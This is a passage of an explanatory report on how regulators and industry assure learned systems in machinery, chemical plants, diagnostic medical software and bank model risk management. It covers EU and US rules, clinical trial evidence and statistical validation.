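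The example for level C shows why separate wiring alone may not be enough. As with runtime assurance, a controller that relies on its protection more often leads to more accidents, even if the protection is as reliable as before. An engineer who claims level D should therefore show that the protection is good enough for the new controller's behaviour.

### Why manufacturers keep the safety function conventional

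Industry mostly puts conventional safety functions around a learned controller, as in runtime assurance. One reason is that supporting a high integrity level by testing alone takes so many hours. A scanner with a long record and a short, checkable program can reach level d by established methods, while a learned detector tested without other evidence would need about three million failure-free hours to support even the least demanding failure rate in that band. Retraining the controller is also simpler, because the scanner's assessment remains valid as long as the arm's top speed and stopping distance stay the same.

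The disadvantage of conventional protection is that a scanner cannot tell a worker from a pallet, so it stops the arm for both. A forklift truck that braked for every box in a warehouse would be useless, so its maker has a strong reason to use a neural network to tell people from objects. The push to put AI inside safety functions is therefore likely to come mostly from makers of mobile machines for crowded places.

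AI design tools are an intermediate case. If a language model writes the arm's stopping logic, engineers can review and test the code as they would a colleague's. This is easier than assuring a network that makes decisions while the arm moves, but it depends on the reviewers finding the tool's mistakes.

TR 5469 is only informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its intended successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* covers the requirements, and work on it formally began in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* covers the examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

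### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented learned controller in a factory runs a distillation column at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, and the controller comes from the automation company Yokogawa. All the performance figures come from these two companies. Yokogawa also sponsored the fullest account, the Control Global article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

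The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers ran most of the plant, but operators still adjusted two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's steam use. ENEOS chose this task because conventional control had failed at it, and did not change the control loops that already worked well.

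The engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. They retrained it whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy savings unclear. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

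The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, no operator had to take over and the column made no substandard product. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed for most of a year, in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure counts only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and it does not measure savings over a better conventional controller. By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without what Sakura called model-related problems.

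This is a good operating record but weak evidence about rare dangerous failures. Four years is about 35,000 hours. Even if every hour were independent and no dangerous failure went unnoticed, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper limit of about one failure in 12,000 hours. Integrity level 1, the lowest, allows at most one in 100,000 hours. The safety argument therefore still has to depend on the conventional alarms and shutdowns, as ENEOS intended.

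Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated controllers that run acid gas removal, the stage that takes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. The companies introduced them in three phases. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would apply. In the companies' first results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, but they were still evaluating the project in detail.

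The main claims about learned controllers in American refineries come from Imubit, which sells controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Imubit said it had more than 90 closed-loop applications in use and raised refinery margins by 30 to 50 cents a barrel, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024). One of its controllers runs a debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids, for the refiner Big West. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) reports that the controller adjusts the column's heating and the temperature of the liquid returned to the top. These accounts show that learned controllers are in commercial use, but they list a vendor's successes and don't give an accident rate.

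### The Machinery Regulation

European law gives manufacturers another reason to keep safety functions conventional. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, manufacturers may assess their own product and declare that it complies. Six categories always need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of these cover safety functions performed by machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

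The maker of a conventional scanner that detects people may self-assess if the scanner meets harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the EU has formally recognised, and a product that meets them is presumed to meet the law's corresponding requirements. A robot arm with a learned motion controller and a conventional scanner can therefore avoid the mandatory outside assessment that a self-evolving person detector would need.

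The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that its developers froze before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components would need the stricter treatment. Parts of the regulation suggest that frozen networks are not covered. For example, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after it goes on sale, and a frozen network does not evolve after sale. Intertek's reading is safer for a manufacturer to follow, but Intertek sells assessments and so has a commercial interest in it.

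Self-evolving machines designed to operate with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Control systems in general must not allow a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

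The regulation also covers changes after sale. A modification, including one to software, is "substantial" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

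Whoever makes a substantial change to a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again. Suppose a factory retrains its robot arm to move twice as fast and has to add a second scanner to the safety controls. If the arm's maker had not planned for this, the factory legally becomes the manufacturer. If the retrained arm stays within its old speed limit and the existing scanner is still sufficient, the change is not substantial, however different the new network is. This test suits conventional protection because it is based on the hazard and the guards. It works less well for a retrained person detector, which could become worse at detecting gloves without anyone realising that the machine needs new protection.

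### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment.

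*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act before the high-risk requirements took effect, postponing them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons are that the harmonised standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July.

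The amendment went further for machinery, removing it from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, once they are available.

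The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned motion controller paired with a reliable scanner would probably fall outside the definition, but its maker would have to argue that the scanner stops the arm whatever the controller does.

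### The unions' objection and the case against duplicate rules

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the change for machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never brakes. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows why the system failed. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those of the AI Act, which leaves a gap until 2028, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not contain. (They date the change to May 2026, when lawmakers reached agreement, but formal adoption came in June and July.)

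The Machinery Regulation partly contradicts them. If the forklift's detector counts as self-evolving, it needs outside assessment and must keep a record of its safety decisions for a year. The regulation also requires protection against tampering and foreseeable attacks on the controls. But it does not require representative training data, which matter greatly for a detector that must recognise people in every kind of clothing. The record would not satisfy the unions either, because it exists only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it, and the driver and the safety representative have no right to see it. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the forklift may not have to keep such a record.

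The gap is also smaller than Ståhl and Romani suggest. The AI Act's requirements for products had not yet begun to apply, and the same amendment delayed them to August 2028 for every product they cover. Machinery will therefore get its AI-specific requirements at the same time as other products if the Commission meets its deadline. If the Commission misses it, the other products will come under the AI Act's requirements automatically and machinery will not, which seems the strongest part of the unions' case.

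Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler rules, arguing that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation duplicate each other. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a vision system for detecting people could fall under both laws. Its maker might have to assess the AI under one and the complete machine under the other. The requirements do overlap. For instance, both laws require record-keeping, for at least six months under the AI Act and for a year under the Machinery Regulation.

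The claim about two separate assessments is weaker. For products that need outside assessment, the AI Act already made its requirements part of that assessment, and it let firms combine their risk management and quality systems. Manufacturers would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions and standards, a burden especially for small firms. Moving the requirements into one law can remove that burden without weakening protection, but only if the delegated act keeps the duties that the Machinery Regulation now lacks, above all those on training data.

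## Diagnostic systems and clinical evidence

When a robot arm's neural network fails, a conventional scanner can still stop the arm. A diagnostic tool's only backup is usually a doctor, who may come to trust it too much, so confidence in the tool has to come mainly from evidence about patients.

Regulators look for several levels of evidence about diagnostic software. Analytical validity means that the software processes its input correctly and consistently, for example by finding the tiny haemorrhages that experts have marked on a retinal photograph. Clinical validity means that the output matches the patient's true condition, in the kinds of people and clinics the tool is meant for. Clinical benefit means that the tool improves patients' health, for example by reducing the number who lose their sight.

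The value of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. If a tool has sensitivity $S$ (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity $C$, and a fraction $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the chance that a flagged patient is ill is

$$\frac{S\pi}{S\pi + (1-C)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose software that reads retinal images has a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 240 have the disease, it flags 209 of the 240 and 71 healthy people, so a positive result is right 75% of the time. If the same software is used in a clinic where only 50 in 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 44 of the 50 and 88 healthy people, so a positive result is right only 33% of the time.

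### A retinal reader in primary care

Those figures come from the trial of IDx-DR, the first system that the FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a doctor reading the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known diabetic eye disease at ten primary care sites, and analysed 819 of them. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. A specialist centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnoses from wider photographs and retinal scans taken by expert photographers.

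IDx-DR exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it could grade 96% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity may be below the target. About 24% of those analysed had the disease, partly because the investigators deliberately recruited some people at higher risk. A clinic where fewer patients have the disease should expect a larger share of its positive results to be false.

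An earlier version of the software had a sensitivity of 96.8% on a public set of photographs. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the trial used a stricter reference standard. But testing on existing photographs can't establish whether a nurse or receptionist can take a usable one, and it can't count disease that the photographs fail to capture. The trial did not follow patients to see whether more of them kept their sight, so it did not test clinical benefit.

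### A sepsis alarm away from home

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The FDA had not reviewed the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. On the ranking measure that COMPOSER's developers used, where 0.5 is chance, the Michigan team found a value of 0.63, compared with values between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's documents.

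At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 7%, the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. This last figure is the most informative, because a score on old records would count an alert as a success even if the doctor had ordered antibiotics an hour earlier.

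A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model scored 0.62 when they used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It did little better than chance when they used only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect doctors' suspicion of sepsis more than sepsis itself.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, making the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommending that each hospital train it on local data. Wong's figures therefore describe the old version. The new version needs to be evaluated at each hospital because training on local data produces a different model at each one.

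### A trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial comes closer to showing clinical benefit. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

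Earlier reports had shown that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, compared with 262 in the control group. The extra detections could have been a bad sign, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. The final results, which Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

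| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening was judged non-inferior, but it has not been shown to prevent interval cancers.

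The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every extra cancer found raises it, whether or not the cancer was dangerous. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the comparison group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra detections may be cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed in the next screening round, or may include harmless tumours. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, and the trial was not designed to measure deaths.

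The trial showed what happens when radiologists see the software's scores and when one of them stops reading most of the images. A test set could have shown only how well the software ranks mammograms. The trial covered one product in one Swedish region, with experienced radiologists.

### Recalls, missing trials and drift

In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. In 2025 Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 such devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls undercount failures because errors that nobody notices don't lead to recalls.

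Performance can also drift after deployment as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Wong and colleagues compared Epic sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after COVID-19 arrived. Patient numbers fell by 35% because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, but alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%, although nobody had changed the model.

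Doctors' performance may also decline after an AI tool is introduced. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors become a weaker backup as they rely on the tool, and testing the software alone would not detect this.

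According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks, the main evidence for many AI devices, do not predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor devices in use, it received more than 100 comments, and the commenters disagreed about who should do the work. The trade news site MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association notes in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for a model that is slowly getting worse.

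### How the FDA lets a device onto the market

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The share is over 96%, according to an association cited in 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead. IDx-DR, which reads retinal images, did so in 2018, and later retinal readers could cite it in their 510(k) applications. The first AI sepsis diagnostic, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, also used De Novo, in 2024. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which makers usually have to run clinical trials.

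The 510(k) route is quicker because it relies on comparison, but comparison can be weak evidence for a learned component, since two networks with the same purpose and similar scores may fail on different patients. A recent petition would have relaxed the process further. According to the American College of Radiology, it would have let a company with one cleared product for detecting, diagnosing or triaging findings on scans launch similar products without a 510(k) if it monitored them after sale. The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the agency's reasons, including varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

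### Planning changes in advance

A maker that retrains its software may need a new FDA submission each time. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the agency has already reviewed. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them, and its later guidance asks for three things:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
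- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

Suppose the maker of software that reads retinal photographs expects clinics to buy a new camera. Its plan might allow retraining on the new camera's photographs, followed by a test on patients whose images the developers have never seen. The update passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity meets a similar rule. If the updated software flags 360 of 400 patients with the disease, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. If specificity also passes, the maker can release the update without another application. If the update fails, the old version stays in use. A plan to detect glaucoma as well would not qualify, because it would change the device's intended use.

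Choosing between versions of a network by their results on the test set also inflates the winner's score. If a team retrains ten equally good versions and submits the one that scores best on the same 400 patients, that version's measured sensitivity would exceed its true sensitivity by about 2.3 percentage points on average, assuming independent errors. Versions of one network share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but a plan should still limit how often developers may reuse a test set.

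The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI devices dates from January 2025. According to 24x7, it covers design, risk management, monitoring and bias over a device's whole life. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported objections from industry groups that the guidance suits complex devices and neglects simple ones. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing this guidance and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

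### Generative AI devices

A device that uses generative AI may answer open-ended questions in its own words, so there is no fixed list of inputs and correct outputs. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper about such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to carry out the paper's ideas.

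The paper classifies each function by its independence and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. In an example that MedTech Dive takes from the paper, a score for future heart trouble is non-directive. Prescribing antibiotics for a throat infection and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke may both be autonomous, but an error in the stroke treatment could do far more harm.

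A conversation can move along the first axis as it goes on. A chat that begins with general information about chest pain may end by telling the patient to stay at home. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA would therefore judge conversations on realistic trajectories, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The suggested tests include how soon a device tells a worsening patient to seek urgent care. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure too. (Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, and it has long lobbied for some of these ideas.)

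The FDA models its approach to evidence on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across patient groups. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, it might run the device silently alongside doctors, use actors as patients, or carry out a prospective study. The paper, as quoted by RAPS, sets the condition that the tests be run on "the final user-facing device", and not on the general-purpose model inside it. This matters because the model's developer may update it without the device maker's involvement. One idea is for model developers to describe their models to the FDA in a voluntary, confidential file.

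Lenz identifies a more basic gap. Pass marks should follow from a statement of what the device must do, but the paper does not explain how to write one for a device whose answers vary. Specifying a learned component is a long-standing problem, and more benchmarks will not solve it. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the two axes do not yet correspond to the existing device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

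The most important question is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for more monitoring after sale. Four months earlier, the FDA had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused the radiology petition. Innolitics favours the exchange because a study before launch tests one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar exchanges before but been reluctant to make them.

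Monitoring by sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and clinicians review 300 random conversations a month. By the $3/n$ rule, they would need about 30,000 reviews, or more than eight years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They could find one sooner by selecting suspicious conversations, but the exchange seems reasonable only where errors are frequent enough to find or mild enough to correct. That would exclude much of the upper end of the consequence axis.

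The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to manage risk but opposes using them as a new classification system, because it fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around categories. The Chamber also rejects tests of general "competency" in favour of tests of specific tasks, and objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. The FDA is considering stronger controls on those tools because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This reason is persuasive unless a clinician checks the output before the patient acts on it.

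Healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to answer for safety and performance, according to Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Holding developers responsible for faults in the product is fair, because a doctor can't inspect a model's training data. The argument is less convincing when a hospital uses a tool outside its intended purpose or ignores a warning that the tool's performance has fallen.

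MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for decisions, under a clinician's supervision. Its clearance is therefore a precedent for constraining a learned component with conventional rules, but gives little indication of how the FDA would treat a model that makes the decisions.

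### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how badly an error could harm the patient. Devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body, and this requirement also makes those that use AI high-risk under the AI Act, whose rules for products start to apply in August 2028. The act has a counterpart to the American change plans. If the maker of a system that keeps learning specifies changes at the first assessment, those changes do not later count as substantial modifications.

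In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that would place some lower-risk software in lower classes. It would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, as lawmakers later did for machinery. This would create the same weakness over training data, but device law, unlike machinery law, already requires clinical evidence.

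Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been testing its rules on real products in a programme called the AI Airlock. The pilot began in 2024 with a handful of products, including a Philips system that drafts summaries of radiology reports and a service from Newton's Tree that monitors other companies' AI for drift. A second phase with seven products followed in 2025. Companies and officials work together on a specific problem, such as how to detect invented findings in a report, often in simulated conditions. Taking part does not give a product regulatory approval. The Airlock can expose gaps in the rules, but its results are a poor guide to how ordinary products perform, because the companies volunteer and get help from the regulator. Since June 2025, device makers selling in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their products in use.

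### Models that hospitals build themselves

Academic hospitals often develop models for their own patients, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch and UC San Diego with COMPOSER. One proposal would regulate these models separately, with the hospital's own oversight replacing an FDA application for each product. Similarly, EU law already lets a hospital make and use its own device without a notified body if the device meets the basic safety requirements and the hospital has a suitable quality system, doesn't pass the device to another organisation, and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

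The Epic study supports part of the case. A hospital that trains and tests a model on its own patients avoids the shift that occurs when a product moves between hospitals, and its engineers can see how nurses respond to alerts. Boussina and colleagues reported that the death rate among San Diego's sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced. The study compared the periods before and after this change, so other changes in care may have contributed.

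But the hospital would be judging its own work, often through colleagues of the people who built the model, and it may have too few patients to notice a problem. If an alarm's sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%, a hospital with 500 sepsis cases a year would probably detect the fall, because the 95% interval around the new figure would run from about 71% to 79%. In a group of patients with only 50 cases, the interval would run from 63% to 87%, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

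A separate regulatory regime seems defensible for a model that stays within one hospital if the hospital first runs it without using its output in patient care, people outside the development team approve it, and the hospital reports the results and any harm to a shared register. The register would let regulators pool data on small groups of patients across hospitals that use similar models. Once the hospital sells or lends the model to another institution, the argument from local knowledge no longer applies, and the exemption should end.

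## Financial models, trading limits and model risk

Banks already manage their models roughly as some hospitals would like to. They build or buy the models, their own staff validate them, and supervisors examine how well the banks manage this process. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7 guided this process until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

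### How a bank checks its own models

Suppose a bank's trading program decides how fast to sell shares using a learned model that predicts how far a sale will push down the price. Under SR 26-2, the bank judges the model's materiality by its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. More material models need more thorough checks. The price model is material if it guides every large client order, but if an analyst uses it only to illustrate a newsletter, the bank may simply list it and watch for wider use.

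Materiality is a little like a safety integrity level, since both match the effort to the consequences of error. But materiality has no numerical target, such as the maximum failure rate that comes with each integrity level.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. This only partly reduces the kind of confirmation bias that Leveson saw in safety cases, because the challengers usually work for the bank that profits from the model.

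Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, SR 26-2 accepts measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. The comparison is weak evidence if both models learned from the same price history, because they may share errors.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. If the price model predicted an average fall of four cents per sale and the real falls averaged six, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
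- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as markets, products and clients change.

Banks normally validate a model before its first use. In urgent cases they may deploy it before validation if they add controls, such as limits on its use. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing vary. An annual review was too infrequent for a model retrained every month, but banks now have no minimum frequency for reviews.

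### What the American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own governance. It covers other AI models, such as the price predictor.

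It is less clear whether the trading program itself counts as a model under SR 26-2, which defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A network trained by reinforcement learning may go straight from market data to an order, without producing an estimate that a validator could compare with the outcome. A bank could treat this network as a model, or it could call it agentic AI and leave it out, because the footnote that excludes agentic AI does not define the term. A fixed cap on order size falls outside the definition of a model because it involves no statistical or financial theory.

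In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. US regulators were also asking banks directly whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

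In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for bank examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. The title uses a recent executive order's new name for ordinary AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This seems a better way to classify trading software than SR 26-2's definition, because it depends on what the software can do. But it creates no new duties. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable standards, though it indicates what examiners may ask about, including rare events that could cause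 serious harm.

Britain's counterpart is SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The content is close to the American guidance, but the scope is wider in ways that matter for learned systems. A model's output may be qualitative, and SS1/23 does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to complex rule-based algorithms that affect important decisions. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

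### Testing a risk model on 250 days

Value at risk is a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $10 million with 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has banks test such models by counting how many of the last 250 trading days (about a year) had losses above the forecast. These days are called exceptions.

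A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but chance can produce more. If the days are independent, the probability of five or more is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^k \; 0.99^{250-k} \approx 10.8\%$$

The committee sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. A worse zone raises a multiplier in the bank's capital calculation, so the bank must hold more capital against its trading risks. The last column shows a model that understates risk, with exceptions twice as common as it predicts.

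| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.5 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.7 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.0 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject about one correct model in nine, while the faulty model lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The yellow zone is a sensible response to this overlap because it raises the bank's costs and prompts an investigation without treating the model as proved wrong. Only the red zone is strong evidence of a fault by itself, since a correct model reaches it about once in 4,000 years.

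More data would separate the two models better. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the faulty one about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the market changes and the bank probably replaces the model.

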